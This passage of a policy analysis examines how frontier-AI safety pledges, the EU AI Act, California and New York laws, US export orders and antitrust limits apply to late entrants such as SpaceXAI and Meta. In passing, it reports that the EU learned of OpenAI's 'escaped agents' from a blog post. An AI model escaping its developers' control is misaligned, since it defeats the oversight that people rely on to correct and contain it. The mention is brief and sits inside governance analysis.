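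Meta's leaders were divided. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed and wrote that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. On the same day, Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would protect against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

Four days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had rallied companies including Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter in favour of open-weight models. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also notes the short gap between the two statements. They are hard to reconcile, because developers cannot take back an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, and followers could keep building on it during a slowdown.

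On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. He proposed outside evaluators inside the leading labs, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that includes China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

The endorsements differed in how much they committed each company to do. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) notes that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own and that Altman promised to do the same. Musk replied "Dario is right," which committed SpaceX to nothing. In 2023, he had also signed an open letter calling for a pause, and he founded xAI the same year. President Trump rejected the whole idea within two days, and by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended it.

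Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* describes a concrete proposal from Musk: rival labs would get a week or two of early access to each new model, and the government would step in only if a developer ignored a security problem that a rival had found. A two-week delay would do little harm, and competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults. The system would also give trailing labs an early look at the leaders' best work, so a company in SpaceXAI's position would gain more than the leaders would.

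In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits on measures such as pretraining loss. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss, as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, so a lab could make large gains while staying within the limit.

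Under a limit of this kind, a late entrant whose loss is still above the limit could continue at full speed while the leaders waited, so the gap would shrink until the entrant reached the limit too. The danger would begin then, if the entrant had not made the same promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their curves, which at least lets outsiders see whether they are keeping to a limit. Outsiders could not hold SpaceXAI or Meta to one without similar figures.

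None of these endorsements visibly slowed any developer. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 in September, Meta released Muse Wonder in October, and Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models afterwards.

### How norms could reach a late entrant

Meta needed researchers who knew how to build frontier models, and some of those it hired seem to have brought safety practices and views on risk with them. At least ten of Meta's named signatories had jobs in safety, alignment, preparedness or AI security, including a director of alignment and risk. Several OpenAI signatories also have "preparedness" in their job titles, so Meta is now organising some of this work in much the same way. Meta's safety grade rose after the change of leadership, but only to a D+.

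This channel mostly failed at xAI, even though the company's founders also came from leading labs. xAI may have lost some researchers by neglecting safety, but people who leave can't change the company from outside, and SpaceX replaced some of that talent by buying Cursor.

A few users avoid Grok because of who controls it. But in the largest known case of customer pressure, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract over a disagreement about safety measures, and xAI and OpenAI filled the gap, according to Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* (2026). The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence contracts. Their motives may have been financial or patriotic, but on this issue the leaders moved towards the late entrants' position.

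Investors had an unusually good opportunity to press SpaceX before its stock market listing. Former OpenAI staff wrote to them about "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record, according to Encode. One signatory was Guidelight AI Standards, a new nonprofit that works to improve frontier companies' safety practices. After the listing went ahead, SpaceXAI published its next two model cards with little or no delay. Investors may have influenced this, but approaching legal deadlines could explain it equally well.

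SpaceX and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, so suppliers of compute lack the power over them that they would have over a start-up that rents. Anthropic itself rents chips from SpaceX, which leaves it badly placed to demand better safety practices from the company. The rent also gives SpaceX money for another attempt at the frontier.

The leaders have more power as suppliers of models. Cursor's customers, for instance, expect to find Claude and GPT in its editor. Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle refuse to sell to rivals that don't meet certain safety standards. Anthropic has already cut off accounts to stop distillation, so refusing customers is practical. But there is no public sign that either company has refused a rival because of poor safety, and if only one did, the rival could switch to the other's models.

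Published frameworks that become law have the best record of influencing late entrants. GovAI agrees with Anthropic that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. As the American and European deadlines approached, Meta and xAI both published fuller frameworks. xAI had already ignored a lot of moral pressure, so the deadlines are the most likely explanation for its improvement.

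These laws mainly copied the duty to write and publish a framework. The promise to pause was the part of Anthropic's original policy that would have burdened a company most, and Anthropic dropped it a few months after California passed its law. Some of the legislators behind these laws now want more. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on every frontier lab to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

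## Which rules reach a late entrant

Leading developers can't make a rival adopt their promises, but governments can. Most rules in force at the end of 2026 apply only to developers that have signed up to them or passed a threshold of training compute or revenue. A well-funded new company can build a strong model before it meets some of those conditions.

### Voluntary pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, promised the White House that they would, among other things, have insiders and outsiders test their models before release. xAI, which had announced itself nine days earlier, did not sign then or when eight more companies joined in September.

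xAI did sign the next set of pledges. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments secured safety commitments from OpenAI, Google, Meta and, as TVC News notes, companies in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within limits they had set themselves. xAI published a draft on time, promised to finish it within three months and took six. The commitments included no penalty for that.

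The latest pledge is the Paris Call, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes any Chinese lab, or SpaceXAI, Meta and Amazon, which had all signed in Seoul. But Google did not sign either, so a company's absence is weak evidence that it is careless about safety.

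The signatory companies promise to disclose known risks and to build ways to shut a model down, even during training. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no common limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The wording hardly matters for an unwilling entrant, which can decline to sign.

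### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, including, as the Chinese business news site Yicai stresses, companies based elsewhere. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

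Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of it. Neither company seems to have changed its position, since the European Commission still lists xAI under the safety chapter alone and doesn't list Meta. The leading Chinese labs aren't listed either.

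A company that refuses the EU code of practice must still obey the law, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. xAI's choice is a little surprising, because it accepted the chapter on severe risks, where its record is weak, but not the chapters on copyright and transparency.

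The rules covered new models from 2 August 2025, but enforcement began only a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include Grok 4, the release that best fits the worry about careless entrants, which came out three weeks before the cut-off.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If SpaceX's revenue continued at its third-quarter 2026 rate for a year, the fine would be at most about $1.8 billion, less than a tenth of the company's capital spending in that quarter alone. For a start-up with no revenue, the maximum is €15 million, which is less than the roughly $26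 million cost of a training run of 10^25 operations. A start-up with billions from investors could treat that as a minor expense, so the power to remove its model from the market matters more than the fine.

Enforcement also takes staff, and the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Yicai quotes Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of OpenAI's escaped agents from a company blog post.

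A developer can also avoid the Act by staying out of Europe. Meta did this in part with Llama 4, whose licence withholds its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. A late entrant that does this gives up a large market, but the Act does not stop it from reaching the frontier elsewhere.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that start training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a short report when they release the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, report their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

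New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments agreed with the governor, its thresholds are close to California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law lets the state stop a release.

The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, so a rich company can't avoid it by putting its AI work in a new subsidiary. SpaceX and Meta each earn far more than $500 million, so their AI divisions face the full duties as soon as they start one large enough training run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 had probably already passed 10^26 operations.

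The requirements are fairly mild, though. The company writes the framework it has to follow, and it can set limits as lax as xAI's. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which SpaceX will earn in about 14 minutes from the rent Anthropic expects to pay. The stronger pressure comes from having to put promises in writing, because employees, investors and courts can then compare them with what the company did.

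### Access before release, and the export order

The American government has tried a threshold based on ability instead. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

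This kind of threshold works well for covering late entrants because it applies regardless of a model's compute or the developer's revenue. But the scheme covers only hacking, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

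On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls the regime ad hoc. DW reports that the department lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including proactively looking for security risks. Both models were available again by 1 July.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and got approval for a broad launch 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Dean Ball, who is on the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), calling the scheme a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

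An order like Anthropic's could reach an American entrant on the day it releases a model, with no threshold to cross first. Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether SpaceXAI or Meta has received one, because the Commerce Department can send these orders confidentially. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking the department whether other developers had received equivalent orders. The question is fair because Grok 4.6 without its safeguards was nearly as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol.

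The order's legal basis is shaky. The Commerce Department had advised companies three times since 2009 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that a bill pending in Congress would give the department the power to regulate such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who prompts a model never receives the model itself. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but export rules don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

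A customer of Anthropic sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic complied and had a strong commercial reason to settle quickly. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, so every week of delay is expensive. A company with SpaceX's other income could afford a longer fight. Just Security predicts that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute.

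The government finished its voluntary framework in August but has not published it, so a newcomer can't plan around it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The secrecy also allows favouritism. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. A well-connected entrant with poor safety practices might then be the last to face any pressure.

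### How a newcomer crosses the thresholds

Suppose investors put $3 billion into an American start-up in January 2027. It has no parent company, rents its chips, and has hired people who know how to train a frontier model efficiently. In the table, its training runs cost about $260 million per 10^26 operations, the rate used earlier, and the laws stay as they are.

| Date | What the start-up does | What begins to apply |
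|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Offers Europeans a first model that took 8 × 10^24 operations (about $21 million) | Basic EU duties |
| December 2027 | Releases a near-frontier model that took 6 × 10^25 operations (about $160 million) | EU duties for systemic risk, but nothing in California or New York |
| June 2028 | Starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations (about $520 million) | California's basic duties |
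| December 2028 | Ends the year with $150 million in revenue | Nothing new |
| December 2029 | Ends the year with $900 million in revenue | Nothing yet, because the test looks at the previous year |
| January 2030 | Continues as before | Full duties in California and New York |

The start-up publishes its first legally required American safety framework 25 months after it gets near the frontier. Its December 2027 model might well be good enough at hacking to exceed the National Security Agency's threshold, but the start-up could decline to join the scheme and risk an export order.

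Anthropic's history suggests that such a delay is realistic. Its annualised revenue was about $900 million at the start of 2025, after very fast growth, so it probably earned less than $500 million during 2024. If California's law had existed then, Anthropic would not have faced the full duties until January 2026, nearly two years after Claude 3 Opus reached the frontier.

A spending test would have covered the start-up sooner. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models, whatever their revenue, so the start-up would have come under it during 2028. The bill also covered some models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, which a compute threshold can easily miss.

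A fixed compute threshold gets weaker every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 a year from now, dropping from California's threshold to Europe's. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude shows that this was already happening by late 2026. California requires a report only for models above its threshold, so on a plain reading most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed none. Anthropic publishes reports anyway, but another company with equally good methods could choose not to.

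Compute thresholds suit late entrants that make up for weaker methods with more chips, because those companies will cross them early. A company that copies or invents better methods may not cross them. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered Grok 3 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about as capable.

Legislators could lower the thresholds, but each reduction would cover more small companies and universities whose models pose little danger. The EU can also designate a model based on its abilities, which is a better solution if the Commission's small staff notices the model in time.

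### The antitrust problem

A slowdown agreed among developers could break the law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like such an agreement. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety might not count. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

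The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each one decides alone to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. The risk is far higher under a formal arrangement in which a developer whose model fails a safety test must stop work and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall somewhere in between. Felstead concludes that the commitment, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also serve as proof of an agreement in court.

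The risk became real on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace. The case looks weak from what is publicly known, at least against SpaceXAI. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in three words, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 three days after the lawsuit. But even a company that wins such a case can spend years on it, and one that loses could have to pay three times the damages.

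This lets a reluctant entrant refuse to join a slowdown and cite its lawyers' advice. Other kinds of private pressure may face the same problem. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to sell their models to a rival with poor safety practices, the rival could call it an illegal boycott.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Felstead thinks guidance would help, but he thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at certain levels of ability, since they wouldn't be conspiring by obeying the law. He considers this the least likely solution in the near term. A statute would also bind an entrant that didn't want to join an agreement.

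### Whether strict rules protect the leaders

Critics suspect that the leaders want regulation because it would keep newcomers out. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture" and says a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the American driver-licensing office) would leave models waiting for approval while China raced ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*). In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the consultant Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and complicated compliance work, and that a ten-person start-up's customers would end up buying from Anthropic.

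Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

Amodei has the better argument about small companies, at least for rules with a high threshold. A ten-person company without $260 million for a training run won't reach California's compute threshold. A company that intends to match the leaders needs billions of dollars for research, so it can afford a compliance department. But exemptions based on revenue also help the start-up in the example, which has $3 billion and almost no sales. An exemption based on spending addresses the critics' concerns nearly as well and leaves a smaller loophole.

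Sacks's point about queues is stronger. Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index for four weeks, so a 30-day review would have taken up its entire lead if GPT-5 had still come out on schedule. Making every model wait 30 days would not change the order of releases, but a newcomer would be at a disadvantage if the regulator worked faster for companies it knows well. Allowing developers to release a model once a fixed deadline has passed would remove most of that disadvantage.

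### Rules that don't need willing leaders

Rules that require companies to report chips and data centres can reach a late entrant earliest. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s. xAI's Colossus was about that size when training began there in July 2024, seven months before xAI released Grok 3. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. These reports show that the chips exist but not what they are used to train. A cluster about half the size of the order's threshold can complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months, so the threshold would need to be lower today.

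Tests before release measure a model's danger more directly. Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. These rules would bind SpaceXAI and Meta whether or not they agreed.

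The proposal's weak part is its compute threshold, which Amodei leaves unspecified. If it were 10^26 operations, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it. One remedy would be to require cheap automated tests at a much lower threshold, perhaps 10^25, and reserve slow, expensive tests for models that score highly. An unwilling developer might still hide a model's abilities or use the model only in-house, so the law would also have to cover internal use.

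Liability, the duty to pay for harm, applies whether or not a developer meets a threshold. It should worry SpaceX and Meta, which have a lot to lose, but it does much less to restrain a start-up that would go bankrupt after a disaster, or a foreign lab with no American assets. Proving which model caused the harm can also be difficult. The Paris Call only recognises that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage.

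Governments could also require cloud companies to check their customers' safety practices before renting them chips. That would give a regulator power over a start-up from its first large training run. But it wouldn't cover the data centres that SpaceX and Meta own, and it would heavily burden OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips. The nearest proposal is the Remote Access Security Act, the pending bill that Mayer Brown describes. It would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American chips through the cloud, so it could affect a Chinese lab but not an American start-up.

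Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate under nearly all of these rules. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so a government has to act before then. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models. An entrant that cared little about safety could therefore make its model impossible to recall by releasing the weights.

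In the table, "domestic" means American, and a company can belong in more than one column.

| Instrument | Rich domestic firm | Foreign lab | Open-weight developer | Renter of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledges | Only if it signs | Only if it signs | Only if it signs | Only if it signs |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it offers models in Europe; heavier duties from 10^25 operations | Same, but fines may be hard to collect | Heavier duties from 10^25 operations; some exemptions below | Same as a rich firm, but with a low maximum fine if it has no revenue |
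| SB 53 and RAISE | In full, once it starts a run above 10^26 operations | Hard to enforce | Same thresholds, but no power to recall weights | Light duties until revenue passes $500 million |
| US access before release | Voluntary, with export controls as a threat | No | Useful only before publication | Voluntary, with the same threat |
| Export order against a model | At once, if courts allow it | No | Before publication at best | At once, if courts allow it |
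| Joint slowdown by developers | Only if it joins, with antitrust risk | Only if it joins | Only if it joins; others can keep using published weights | Only if it joins, with antitrust risk |
| Chip and data-centre reporting (rescinded) | Yes, before its first large run | Only for clusters in the United States | Depends on who owns the chips | Through the cloud company |
| Mandatory tests before release (proposed) | Yes, above the threshold | Only if it wants American customers | Yes, if the tests come before publication | Yes, above the threshold |
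| Liability | Yes, after harm | Hard to collect | Hard to prove the cause | Yes, but it may be unable to pay |
| Conditions on rented compute (proposed) | Not for chips it owns | Yes, if it rents American chips | Only if it rents | Yes, from its first large run |
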